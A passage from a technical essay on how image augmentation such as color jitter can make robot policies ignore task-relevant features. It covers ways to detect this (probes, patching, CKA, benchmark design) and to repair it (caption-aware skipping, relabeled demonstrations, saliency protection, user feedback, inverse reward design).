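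A successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the color. A probe on the frozen vision encoder in *MolmoB0T* could find color even if the later layers had learned to ignore it. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal representations of their robot policies, which were given different instructions in the same scenes. The probes identified the newly named object with high accuracy, but the robots still mostly went for the old one.

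Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in a layer by replacing that layer's output with its output for a different input and checking whether the behavior changes. In the cup task, they would run the policy on a picture with the red pad on the left but insert a layer's output from the color-swapped picture. If the arm then goes right, the policy uses information in that layer.

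Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks by replacing the internal state that guides its actions with a state computed for another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 trials without the replacement. It never completed the other task. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice of object, but it doesn't isolate one feature, because the replacement changed visual information as well as the instruction.

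Replacing too little can also give a misleading result. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using pictures of three colored squares in a row. Probes on the patches that held the squares predicted each square's place in the row almost perfectly. Yet swapping the data for those patches between the left and right squares didn't reliably change the model's answers unless the swap also included the strips of background around the squares. The model had stored the order across whole strips of the image, including the empty background.

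### Similarity between original and altered images

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures invariance without training a probe. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, used it to compare a network's representations of a set of photographs with its representations of altered copies. If each row of a matrix *X* represents one original photograph and the same row of *X_A* represents its altered copy, they compute

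*K = XXᵀ*, *L = X_A X_Aᵀ*,

*CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))*.

*K* and *L* record how similar each pair of photographs is before and after the alteration, respectively. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two patterns of similarity agree. CKA is 1 when the patterns differ at most by a constant scale factor and 0 when they are unrelated.

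By this measure, encoders trained without labels were largely invariant to the transforms used in their training, including color jitter. Two methods based on clustering were somewhat less invariant. Gwilliam and Shrivastava conclude that encoders with color invariance are "destined to underperform" where color is critical, such as in recognizing birds. That seems too strong, since default jitter reduced accuracy only slightly on the larger bird photographs that Zini and colleagues tested.

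CKA can also be high when the network still represents the feature that an augmentation randomizes. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, one for shape and one for color, and the shape number has three times the standard deviation across photographs. An augmentation replaces every color with a random one. The color numbers of the original and altered photographs are now unrelated, but CKA is still 81/82, or about 0.99, because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. A designer who read this as color invariance would be wrong, because the network records the color of every image. Using images that differ mainly in color avoids the problem.

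### Features that survive along another path

If a probe finds no color information in one layer, the policy may still get it elsewhere, because many networks have connections that skip layers and a robot may have a second camera with its own encoder.

The experiment with colored squares shows how a model can make up for missing information. The researchers removed all trace of the squares' order from the data the vision encoder passed to the language model, but kept the colors. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Replacing the data for the squares in the language model's middle layers now changed the answers, so the order had been reconstructed in those layers. This reconstruction was possible because the language model still received the patches in sequence, so it can't restore a color that is missing from every input.

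The left-right study by Cui and colleagues gives a weaker hint of the same thing. Language models number the image patches they receive. Mirroring those numbers changed only 2.5% of InternVL3-2B's answers while the vision encoder's column codes were intact. After the researchers removed the column codes, accuracy fell to about chance. Mirroring the numbers then flipped 20.5% of the answers to the 44 questions that the model still got right for both the original and the mirrored image. With so few questions, the true rate could be from 11% to 35%.

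If removing a feature from one layer doesn't change a policy's behavior, the policy may still use the feature through another path. A contrast pair at the input avoids this problem because it changes the feature on every path.

### What robustness benchmarks reward

Robustness benchmarks change the scene and measure how much of a policy's success remains. If they change only things that don't matter to the task, a policy that ignores those things loses none of its success. For example, the measure Raileanu and colleagues used for background changes would give its best possible score to a policy that ignored the image entirely. Benchmarks that count success do require the policy to see something, but not the features they vary.

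Suppose a benchmark tests placing a cup on a single pad under lamps of different colors. A colorblind policy succeeds in 90% of trials under every lamp, while a policy that uses color succeeds in 84% because it makes more mistakes under some lamps. If some trials instead require choosing between a red and a green pad, the colorblind policy succeeds in only 45% of those trials, but it keeps the higher average until they make up more than 13% of the benchmark.

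In tests on *LIBERO-PRO*, Chen and colleagues separate nuisance changes from counterfactual changes. The old movement still works after a nuisance change, such as a rephrased instruction or a new object texture, but the robot needs a different movement after a counterfactual change, such as swapped object positions or a new target. For both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, every nuisance score was higher than every counterfactual score in the same suite. Success with counterfactual changes was at least 42 points lower than on the original tasks. Averaging over all the changes would partly hide this drop.

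An observer who didn't know the instruction could also have mistaken many of the failures for successes. In 381 further trials with π0.5, 69% of the attempts followed a movement familiar from training, and only 4% were incoherent.

Some benchmarks penalize the correct response. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, flipped images horizontally or vertically for questions that combine counting with position, such as how many pans are to the left of a kettle. Accuracy fell from 30.94% to 24.82%, and they interpret this drop as "a lack of spatial invariance". But a horizontal flip moves pans from the left of the kettle to the right, so the correct count can change.

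One example asks how many brooms are to the right of some hanging plants. The listed answer is 1, and the model answered 1 for the original image and 2 for the flipped one. If the scoring kept the original answers, as this example suggests, some of the lost accuracy came from answers that were correct for the flipped image but marked wrong. Recomputing the correct answers for the flipped images would show how much.

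## Keeping the benefit of augmentation without losing the feature

If color jitter has taught a policy to ignore the difference between red and green, a designer could turn the jitter off, but the policy might then fail under different lighting. Researchers have developed several ways to keep the robustness without losing color information. All of them require information about which features matter. Depending on the method, it comes from the instruction, the training target, the policy itself, a list of transforms or the reward.

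### Skipping the transform when the text names the feature

A program can check the text for color words before it applies color jitter to the image. *Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2023) does this for phrase grounding, in which a network receives a photograph and a caption and draws a box around each object the caption mentions. The method skips color jitter if the caption contains a color word. In the cup task, pictures with the instruction "put the cup on the red pad" would keep their colors, while pictures with "put the cup on a pad" could still be jittered.

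Deleting the color word instead would cause a different error. Suppose a photograph shows a red cup and a blue cup, and the caption is "a red cup". Without "red", the caption matches both cups, but the training data has a box for only one of them.

The researchers tried two rules for flips. The first skips the flip if the caption contains "left" or "right". The second flips the image and swaps the direction words, using a list that includes forms such as "leftmost", but doesn't flip if the wording isn't on the list. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the true ones.

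| Augmentation | Flickr30k | Referring expressions | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| Color jitter, skipped if the caption names a color | 32.4 | 29.6 | 20.2 |
| Flip, skipped if the caption names a side | 34.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Flip, with direction words exchanged | 34.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |

Exchanging the words had the largest effect on referring expressions, which are short descriptions that single out one object, often by saying which side it is on. Exchanging the words avoids wrong examples, as skipping does, but also creates new correct ones.

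Color jitter helped less, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the color words in about 49% of the captions. But the comparison includes no run with ordinary jitter or ordinary flips, so we can't tell how much damage the skipping prevented.

Skipping the augmentation works less well when nearly every instruction names the feature. If the robot's only instruction is "put the cup on the red pad", the program never applies jitter, and the policy gains no robustness to lighting. A transform that keeps red recognizably red, such as Planckian Jitter, would suit that case better.

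The method also can't detect that a color matters if the instruction doesn't mention it. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) describes a kitchen task in which the robot should take the pot off the stove if a light on the stove is green, and put butter into the pot if the light is red. An instruction such as "continue cooking" contains no color word, so the program would apply jitter and could change the light from green to red.

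### Changing the target along with the image

Instead of avoiding a transform, the designer can update the target to match it, as with mirrored actions and words. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, do this for the colors and materials in recorded robot demonstrations. The inputs are the videos from two cameras, the instruction and the recorded actions. The method has four main steps:

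- A vision-language model describes the scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as an object's color.
- A video generator redraws both camera views to match the new description, guided by the outlines in the original frames.
- The vision-language model rewrites the instruction, so that "the black bowl" can become "the red metal bowl".
- The new episode keeps the original actions, because the objects haven't moved.

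In one test, a robot arm had to put a cube on a tray. The researchers recorded 43 demonstrations with a red cube and made a blue version of each, with an instruction that named the blue cube. They then put both cubes on the table, which never happened in training, and told the robot to take the blue one. A policy trained only on the original recordings succeeded in 0 of 21 trials, while one also trained on the blue versions succeeded in 9.

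With the original red-cube instruction, success fell from 14 of 20 trials to 10 of 20. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34), but 20 trials are too few to rule out a real loss.

The evidence that the policy learned to follow the color word is weaker. Each training scene held only one cube, so the network could fit the data without using the instruction. A policy that always picked the blue cube would also have passed the test, and Kim and colleagues don't report trials with both cubes on the table and an instruction to take the red one. Random choice is a less likely explanation, because a policy that picked a cube at random and handled it successfully half the time would get nine or more successes only about 6% of the time.

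The same method can also teach a policy to ignore color. A second robot learned four placement tasks from 100 demonstrations with black objects, plus seven recolored versions of each demonstration. The recolored versions raised its success rate on objects in new colors from 0% to 47.5%. Ignoring color was correct here because the color of the objects didn't affect the task.

In simulation, mixing recorded and redrawn episodes left the success rate on LIBERO almost unchanged (96.5%, against 96.9% with recordings alone) and raised it on LIBERO-Plus from 82.3% to 85.5%. On LIBERO-Plus, success fell most on reworded instructions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting step, which moved the training instructions away from the benchmark's wording. They don't compare their method with color jitter, which they consider a much narrower change.

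The main weakness is that the rewritten instruction is based on the edited description, not the finished video. If the generator leaves the cube red, the instruction still reads "blue", and the researchers didn't filter out such errors. The generator also receives only outlines, so it changes much more than the intended attribute. In the cup task, an edit meant for the table could turn the red pad orange or green while the instruction still referred to a red pad. A person or another program would need to check the pads' colors in the finished video.

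### Protecting the pixels that affect the policy

A designer may not know which parts of the image matter. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, use the current policy to find them. Their method, task-aware Lipschitz augmentation, disturbs a small area around each pixel and measures how much the policy's output changes:

*K_ij = D_TV(π(·|Φ(o, i, j)), π(·|o)) / d(Φ(o, i, j), o)*

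Here *o* is the original image, Φ(*o, i, j*) is the image disturbed around pixel (*i, j*), and *d* is the distance between the two images. *D_TV*, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If a disturbance changes the probabilities of "left" and "right" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, *D_TV* is 0.4.

The method protects every pixel whose *K* is at least the average for the image. If *M* is 1 for protected pixels and 0 for the rest, and *o′* is a strongly altered copy of the image, the network trains on

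*õ = M ⊙ o + (1 − M) ⊙ o′*,

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The method recomputes the map at every training step.

The next table gives scores on a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. DrQ uses only small shifts, while SVEA strongly alters the whole image.

| Scene | DrQ | SVEA | Task-aware Lipschitz augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scene | 136 | 49 | 124 |
| New arm color | 68 | 21 | 55 |
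| New platform color | 0.8 | 24 | 89 |
| Both | 1 | 13 | 36 |

Protecting pixels kept most of DrQ's score in the training scene and did much better with a new platform color. The standard deviations are large, up to 40 for the new method, but a pushing task showed a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues also tried protecting random patches in other tasks, and this hurt training in some of those tasks. The benefit therefore depends on which pixels the method protects, not only on how many.

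*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* applies a similar idea to imitation learning, but with degrees of protection. It computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the image encoder's output on a scale from 0 to 1, and caps the values at 0.8. It then blends the training image *x* with a random picture *x₀*:

*x\* = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ x₀*

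Suppose a pure red pad lies under a pure green part of the random picture. With a saliency *s* of 0.8, the pad's hue shifts by only 15 degrees, so it still looks red. With a saliency of 0.2, the hue shifts by 105 degrees, and the pad looks green.

The researchers measured the gap between a baseline policy's success rate in the original scene and each policy's success rate with new backgrounds and extra objects. In simulation, the gap was 0.60 with random crops alone, 0.24 when they also blended in random pictures at a constant strength, and 0.14 with the saliency map. On a real robot, the gaps were 0.71, 0.18 and 0.05. Most of the improvement came from the random pictures, though the saliency map added a useful amount.

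A person can't easily check these maps. While the robot lifted a metal nut, the salient area moved away from the nut. While it fitted the nut onto a peg, the front camera's map missed both objects, though the gripper camera's map highlighted the peg and the hole. A map that omits an object isn't necessarily wrong, because the policy may not need that object in every view.

### The circularity in using the policy's own map

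Both methods protect what the policy already uses, so they can fail to protect a feature it hasn't learned yet. In the kitchen task, suppose the policy ignores the stove light early in training. Disturbing the light doesn't change the policy's output, so *K* is near zero there and the method allows strong augmentation. In the altered images, the light's color no longer indicates the right action. Training on those images doesn't teach the policy to use the light, so the next map leaves the light unprotected again.

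Unaltered images can break this cycle. Yuan and colleagues train the Q-network on the original images as well as the altered ones. The saliency-guided method alters only half of each batch, and only after the first ten passes through the data. If the light predicts the right action in the unaltered images, the policy can learn to use it, and later saliency maps will then protect it from alteration.

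Unaltered images can't help if earlier training made the policy's frozen encoder insensitive to color, because the light's color never reaches the policy.

The red and green pads are less vulnerable than the stove light. Even a colorblind policy has to find a pad to put the cup down, so disturbing a pad's edges may change the policy's output. The map would then protect those pixels, including their color. The light is useful only for its color, so nothing else would lead the map to protect it.

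The circularity can also preserve an agent's reliance on irrelevant features. The agent described earlier, which responded to stars behind a running cheetah, would mark the stars as important, and the method would protect them from augmentation.

One approach is to identify the important objects without using the policy. *RoboAug* (2026) preserves the robot arm and everything in the image that determines the demonstrated action, such as the objects the arm handles, the containers they go into and any obstacles. It alters only the rest of the image. *Augmentron* (2026) uses a language model to turn task descriptions into prompts for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images. The method locates the robot arm from its recorded joint positions and known shape.

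This approach depends on the description instead. "Put the cup on the red pad" doesn't mention the green pad, so a program that follows the text too literally might protect only the cup and the red pad. It could then repaint the green pad red, giving the robot two possible targets. The stove light would also be unprotected unless the description mentioned it.

*RoboMP-DINOv2* avoids this problem in the kitchen by randomizing colors only in chosen regions and leaving the light unchanged. This works if the person choosing the regions knows that the light matters.

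### Keeping a separate representation for each transform

An encoder trained without labels may later serve many tasks, only some of which depend on color. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains one encoder with several output subspaces. One subspace is invariant to every transform, and each of the others is sensitive to one transform and invariant to the rest.

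With color jitter and rotation, the method makes four versions of a photograph. The first has a random color setting and rotation. The second has new values for both, the third keeps the first version's color setting but has a new rotation, and the fourth keeps the first version's rotation but has a new color setting. In the color subspace, the third version is the correct match for the first. The second and fourth count as mismatches even though they show the same photograph, so the network has to record color to distinguish them from the third.

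To test whether this preserves information, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier to identify which of four rotations had been applied to an image. They also tested recognition of 100 kinds of objects. The baseline was MoCo, a standard contrastive method.

| Training | Rotation identified | Object identified |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
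| MoCo with the same random rotation for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Random rotation with its own subspace | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation in the usual way removed much of the information about an image's orientation, and the separate subspace more than restored it. Applying the same rotation to both views barely helped, probably because the network still never had to distinguish a photograph from a rotated copy.

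The method also improved recognition of 1,010 species of plants and animals, a task in which color often matters. Accuracy rose from 36.2% with MoCo to 46.1% with the combined subspaces, but the two encoders also differed in other ways. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo several outputs and the same set of transforms, it reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for the subspaces, so the separation itself may account for only about 2.5 points.

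Restoring a feature can also restore a misleading cue. On corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, adding the texture subspace to the fully invariant one lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1%, while adding the rotation subspace raised it to 52.6%. The classifier had learned to rely on texture, which corruption damages.

The designer must also decide in advance which transforms get a subspace. Xiao and colleagues gave separate subspaces to color, rotation and texture, but none to crops, flips or blur. Their encoder therefore has no subspace dedicated to left and right, and the method does nothing to protect objects near the edge of the image. They tested the method only on image classification, so it is unknown how well a robot policy would use the subspaces.

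### Choosing transforms by the agent's return

A designer could also let the agent's results decide. Raileanu and colleagues combined DrAC with an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which balances using the transform that has worked best with trying the others. Before update number *t*, the method selects

*f_t = argmax over f of [Q_t(f) + c √(log t / N_t(f))]*.

*Q_t(f)* is a score for the transform *f*, not the Q-value of an action. It is the agent's average return, or total reward, after updates that used *f*. The method measures this return by running the new policy after each update, and it averages only recent results because the agent keeps improving. *N_t(f)* counts how often the method has selected *f*, and *c* sets how much the method explores.

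Suppose that by update 100 in the cup task, the method has used crop 60 times with an average return of 0.8 and grayscale 10 times with an average of 0.5. With *c* = 0.1, the exploration term is about 0.03 for crop and 0.07 for grayscale. The totals are 0.83 for crop and 0.57 for grayscale, so the method selects crop without anyone having to specify that color matters.

Raileanu and colleagues chose among eight transforms on the 16 Procgen games. The scores are percentages of the score of PPO without augmentation.

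| How the method chooses a transform | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| At random before each update | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| Best transform for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| UCB | 118.9 | 139.7 |

UCB matched the best fixed choice without a separate training run for every transform. Its 7-point lead over always cropping is less certain, because the standard deviations are 8.4 and 11.0.

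The method settled on color jitter in the game Ninja and on crop in Dodgeball, which were also the best fixed augmentations for those games. The researchers found such preferences hard to guess. Color jitter worked best in both Ninja and Miner, although the two games look quite different, while random convolution worked best in Jumper, which looks similar to Ninja.

This selection works only if the return depends on the feature. If the reward model is colorblind, grayscale doesn't lower the measured return, and the method may even select it if it makes training easier.

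A reward that includes color can also be too weak a signal to stop the method from choosing grayscale. As with average benchmark scores, a small gain on most episodes can outweigh a large loss on the few that depend on color. Giving those few episodes more weight in the return would counter this.

The set of transforms matters too. None of the eight options was "no augmentation", so the rule had to pick a transform even in a game where all of them did harm. Raileanu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that one type of augmentation is best throughout training.

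### What someone has to know in advance

| Repair | What it assumes | When it fails in the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the transform | The instruction names every feature that matters | The instruction says "the correct pad" |
| Change the target as well | Someone knows how the target should change, and the altered image matches it | The video shows a red pad but the instruction says "blue" |
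| Protect important pixels | The policy already uses the feature, or a description identifies the right objects | A colorblind policy marks only the cup and the gripper |
| Keep separate subspaces | The designer has listed the transforms that might matter, and later training can select the right subspace | Color has no subspace of its own |
| Choose by return | The reward depends on the feature strongly enough to affect the average | The reward is the same for both pads |

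For the cup task in a simulator, changing the target is probably best, because the simulator can update the instruction or reward without error. Such edits are less reliable with recorded videos. There, skipping strong color jitter when the instruction names a color is simpler and less likely to introduce wrong targets.

A designer can combine repairs, for example by skipping color jitter when the instruction mentions color and choosing among the remaining transforms by the return each one produces. But if none of the instruction, the training targets and the reward indicates that color matters, no combination of repairs can recover that fact, and the designer would have to learn it from the user.

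## How far to trust a designer's choice of invariances

### Reasons for doubt

After experiments on 16 video games, Raileanu and colleagues concluded that intuitions about the best transform for a game "might be misleading", because similar-looking games sometimes did best with different transforms.

This finding is only indirect evidence that designers misjudge relevance, because it shows which transform raises the score, not which features matter. A designer could correctly judge that color and texture are both irrelevant in a game and still fail to predict that random convolution would train a better agent than color jitter.

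A more direct problem is that the same visual information can be irrelevant in one state of a task and crucial in another, according to *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026). For example, shadows and surface textures sometimes show how an object is turned. In the cup task, the pads' color is irrelevant while the arm reaches for the cup but decisive once the arm has to turn toward a pad.

Which features are relevant also depends on the user. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. When an owner with a glass mug says "get my mug", the robot crashes into the coffee table. If the owner wants all mugs handled alike, the designer can safely train the robot to ignore the material. But another owner may regard a glass object as a cup, not a mug, and then the material matters. Peng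 and colleagues argue that the designer can't know in advance which kind of owner the robot will have.

### Searching for the edit that fixes the robot

Their solution is to ask the user, but users often can't tell which feature caused a failure. The method therefore looks for a likely cause first:

- The robot attempts the task in the user's scene. If the user judges the attempt a failure, the user demonstrates the task once.
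- A program edits the scene's image, for example by changing an object's color or removing an object, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
- The user sees the failed attempt next to the successful one from the edited scene, and says whether the edited feature should matter.
- If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with every value of that feature on its list, keeps the user's actions, and trains the policy on the copies.

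Peng and colleagues call the attempt in the edited scene a counterfactual demonstration. The search minimizes the number of changed features, subject to

*|a_t(edited) − a_t(user)| < ε* at every step *t*,

where *a_t(edited)* is the policy's action in the edited scene, *a_t(user)* is the user's action, and *ε* is the largest difference allowed.

Suppose the cup robot trained only with red pads, and a user's only pad is orange. The robot puts the cup down beside the pad, so the user steers the arm to the pad once. Recoloring the table or the cup doesn't help, but when the program turns the pad red, the policy moves as the user did. If the user says that any pad will do, the program makes copies of the demonstration with blue, green and yellow pads, but if the user says that color matters, the robot trains only on the original.

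The final step is ordinary color augmentation, but the user has confirmed that color is irrelevant before it begins.

### The study with 20 people

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves to a colored goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, opens a door and goes to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colors.

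Twenty people, about 10% of whom had worked with machine learning, each judged 12 failures, giving 240 responses. Some failures came from an object's new color or shape and others from an added object. The rest came from something the program couldn't edit, such as a new location, and for these the correct answer was "none".

Participants identified the cause significantly more often with counterfactual demonstrations in all three domains (*p* < 0.001 in each). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has the most features to choose from.

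This shows that people can read counterfactual demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence that the whole method works in a home. The counterfactuals were based on demonstrations from an ideal demonstrator, not from the participants. Participants also seem to have judged each failure twice, first without the counterfactual and then with it, although the researchers call the experiment "between-subject". If they did, part of the improvement could come from seeing the failure a second time.

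The researchers then fine-tuned policies and found that more accurate feedback led to more efficient learning. They augmented the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random one otherwise, rather than training on each participant's actual answers. Real mistakes may be less random, for instance if many people wrongly blame color.

### When people accept the wrong invariance

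In some tasks, the goal depended on the edited feature. For example, the instruction was "go to the blue goal", but the counterfactual showed the agent succeeding with a red one. Participants correctly rejected the edit 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those on matching tasks where the feature was irrelevant, so they weren't answering the same way for every feature.

The other 21% of answers would have led to a harmful invariance, even though the researchers assigned the goals and examples such as "go to the blue goal" state the relevant feature outright. A user with an unstated preference might do worse, or might do better because the preference is their own.

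Asking users whether color matters could still be much safer than assuming it doesn't. Suppose 100 households buy the cup robot, and color matters in 30 of them. A designer who trains every robot to ignore color fails all 30. A designer who asks fails about six, if users make the same errors as in the study. Some of the other 70 might wrongly say that color matters, which would make their robots less robust, but Peng and colleagues don't report how often people made that mistake.

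The fine-tuning tests covered only tasks where the feature was irrelevant, so they don't measure how much a wrongly accepted invariance would have hurt the policy.

In a pilot in VIMA, five people tried to identify the relevant features without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the objects' shapes mattered, but they added the colors because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's color but not its shape, because the goal they saw was a pan and they didn't imagine it could be anything else.

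If a designer lists an unnecessary feature as task-relevant, the robot misses some useful augmentation, whereas omitting a relevant feature can teach it to treat a blue bowl as a blue pan.

### What the designer still decides

Peng and colleagues assume that the designer has a list of the kinds of features that can vary and an image editor that can change them. They don't assume that the list is complete, but the program can only propose edits on it. If the list has colors and shapes but not positions, the program can't find a failure caused by the pad's position.

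The question about relevance is also coarse. A user may want the robot to accept blue and green pads but not red ones. The method allows either one specific color or every color, and the researchers leave finer distinctions to future work.

The search can also take a lot of computation, because the program may have to run the policy on every possible change. With two objects in VIMA, there are 2 × (28 + 80) = 216 ways to change a single shape or color, and 16,144 ways to change two of these features at once. Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively, and they used privileged information about the order of the objects that wouldn't be available in a real home.

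The user therefore decides whether a proposed feature matters, but the designer decides which features the program can propose.

### The case for relying on designers

No designer can avoid assumptions. A camera that returns 100 by 100 pixels loses small print, and a grayscale camera loses color, so using either one assumes that the lost detail is irrelevant. Many rules also fit the data from a limited number of trials, so choosing one requires a further assumption.

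Designers' assumptions can also be very useful. Random crop raised the score on Walker Walk about 22-fold, and a single guess, cropping in every Procgen game, produced most of the gain achieved by automatically selecting augmentations based on return.

Raileanu and colleagues also tried replacing the list of transforms with a small convolutional network that altered the images, which they adjusted according to how well the agent learned. On new levels, this agent's mean score was 101.2% of PPO's, compared with 139.7% when transforms were selected from a standard list of eight. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because such a network can change colors and textures but can't easily imitate a random crop, which was the best transform in half of the games. Still, the designers' list included useful transforms that the network didn't replace.

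The large gains came from combining a good list with either a good guess or an effective way to use the agent's results. The list alone was not enough, since the score was only 105.3% when a separately trained network chose from the same eight transforms.

The pilot results don't support replacing designers' judgment with users' unaided lists either. A more promising approach is to start with the designer's assumption and revise it using evidence from the user.

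### A belief that evidence can change

Suppose a designer is 95% sure that the pads' color is irrelevant. A person then puts the cup on one of the two pads, choosing again each time, for several trials. The person chooses red with probability 0.9 if color matters, allowing for occasional slips, and 0.5 if it doesn't.

The initial odds that color matters are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Each red choice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After *n* red choices in a row, they are

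*odds that color matters = (1/19) × 1.8ⁿ*.

After five red choices, the probability that color matters is 49.9%. A sixth raises it to 64%, so the designer should now think color probably matters. A green choice would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cancels almost three red choices.

| Initial belief that color is irrelevant | Red choices in a row needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2 |
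| 95% | 6 |
| 99% | 8 |
| 99.9% | 12 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

A designer who is very confident that a feature is irrelevant needs only a few more observations than a less confident one to learn that it matters. If the designer is 100% confident, however, the odds that the feature matters start at zero and stay there whatever the person does.

If an encoder fully ignores color, the learner can't tell whether a person chose red or green, so the person's choices can't change what it learns about color. This is true even if the designer was only 60% sure that color was irrelevant. To make that assumption revisable, the designer has to keep color somewhere in the system, such as in the stored original images or in a part of the network that still encodes it.

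It may also be right to stop the augmentation well before the probability that color matters reaches 50%. Suppose wrongly ignoring color lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points, while wrongly using it lowers it by 5 points because the policy becomes more sensitive to lighting. Ignoring color is then the worse choice once the probability that it matters exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If that probability starts at 5%, two red choices are enough to raise it above this threshold.

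The calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that both pads are available. If only a red pad is on the table, choosing it is not evidence that the person cares about color. If the red pad is always on the left, six red choices are also six left choices, and the person might care about the side. The pads therefore have to swap places, as they do in the cup task.

### A stated reward as evidence

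*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to rewards. It proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as its definition, because designers usually have particular training scenes in mind when they write a reward.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has only dirt, grass and the target, so her reward has no term for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it has no reason to go around. But a reward with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on Alice's map, so the robot can't infer from her reward that lava is safe.

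The formal model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

*P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)*

*V* is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and *β* measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule turns this formula into probabilities for the possible true rewards. The robot samples from these rewards and plans for the worst case in the sample.

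Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the inferred rewards entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. They also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings in the test.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, the results were similar to the simple version's. When a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse.

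### Treating a transform list the same way

A learner can also treat a designer's list of transforms as evidence about the goal. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the goal depends on color, then finds out that the designer chose color jitter strong enough to hide the difference between the pads. What the learner can infer from this choice depends on the scenes the designer had in mind.

If the training scene had only a red pad, jitter would have worked equally well whether or not color mattered. The choice therefore reveals nothing. If the scene had both pads and the goal was the red one, jitter would have lowered success from 100% to 50%, and a competent designer would probably have rejected it. Applying the formula above to a choice between jitter and no jitter gives these probabilities that color is irrelevant:

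| Designer's skill, *β* | Only a red pad in training | Both pads in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chooses at random) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |

A designer's skill therefore matters only if the training scenes would have exposed the mistake. Inherited settings also deserve little trust under this model. When a team keeps its default augmentations for consistency with earlier training, nobody has compared the options for the new task, so *β* should be close to zero.

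The parallel is imperfect, because designers also choose transforms for reasons unrelated to the goal. A transform can stabilize training or help with new lighting, so a designer might choose jitter even though it somewhat hurts performance on color-dependent trials. A realistic model would have to include those benefits in *V*.

Designers' mistakes may also be systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple error model but acknowledge that designers may have consistent biases. If most designers think of color as a property of the lighting, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments. The same caution applies to *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment and the robot combines them as independent evidence. A designer could also write a separate transform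 list for each kind of scene, but copies of the same list wouldn't be independent evidence.

The parallel also fails if the encoder has already lost the feature. A robot can infer from rewards that red might matter, but it still has to detect which pad is red. The poor results with the terrain classifier show a milder form of this problem, since it had no category for lava.

Planning for the worst case can work well in the cup task. If the robot is unsure whether any pad will do or only the red one, the red pad is safe either way. But if the goal might also be the green pad alone, neither pad is safe, and the robot has to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize that worst-case planning makes robots avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

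Finally, inverse reward design assumes that the designer knows the true reward, at least implicitly, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for Alice, who is programming her own robot, but not for a factory designer whose customers disagree about whether a glass mug is a mug. In that case, evidence about the true reward has to come from the customers.

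### Relevance judgments from language models

A language model can use the user's instruction to make an initial guess about which features are relevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such guesses to learn rewards for a robot arm that delivers a mug. It describes the scene with 19 numbers, including the positions of a laptop, a table and a person. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

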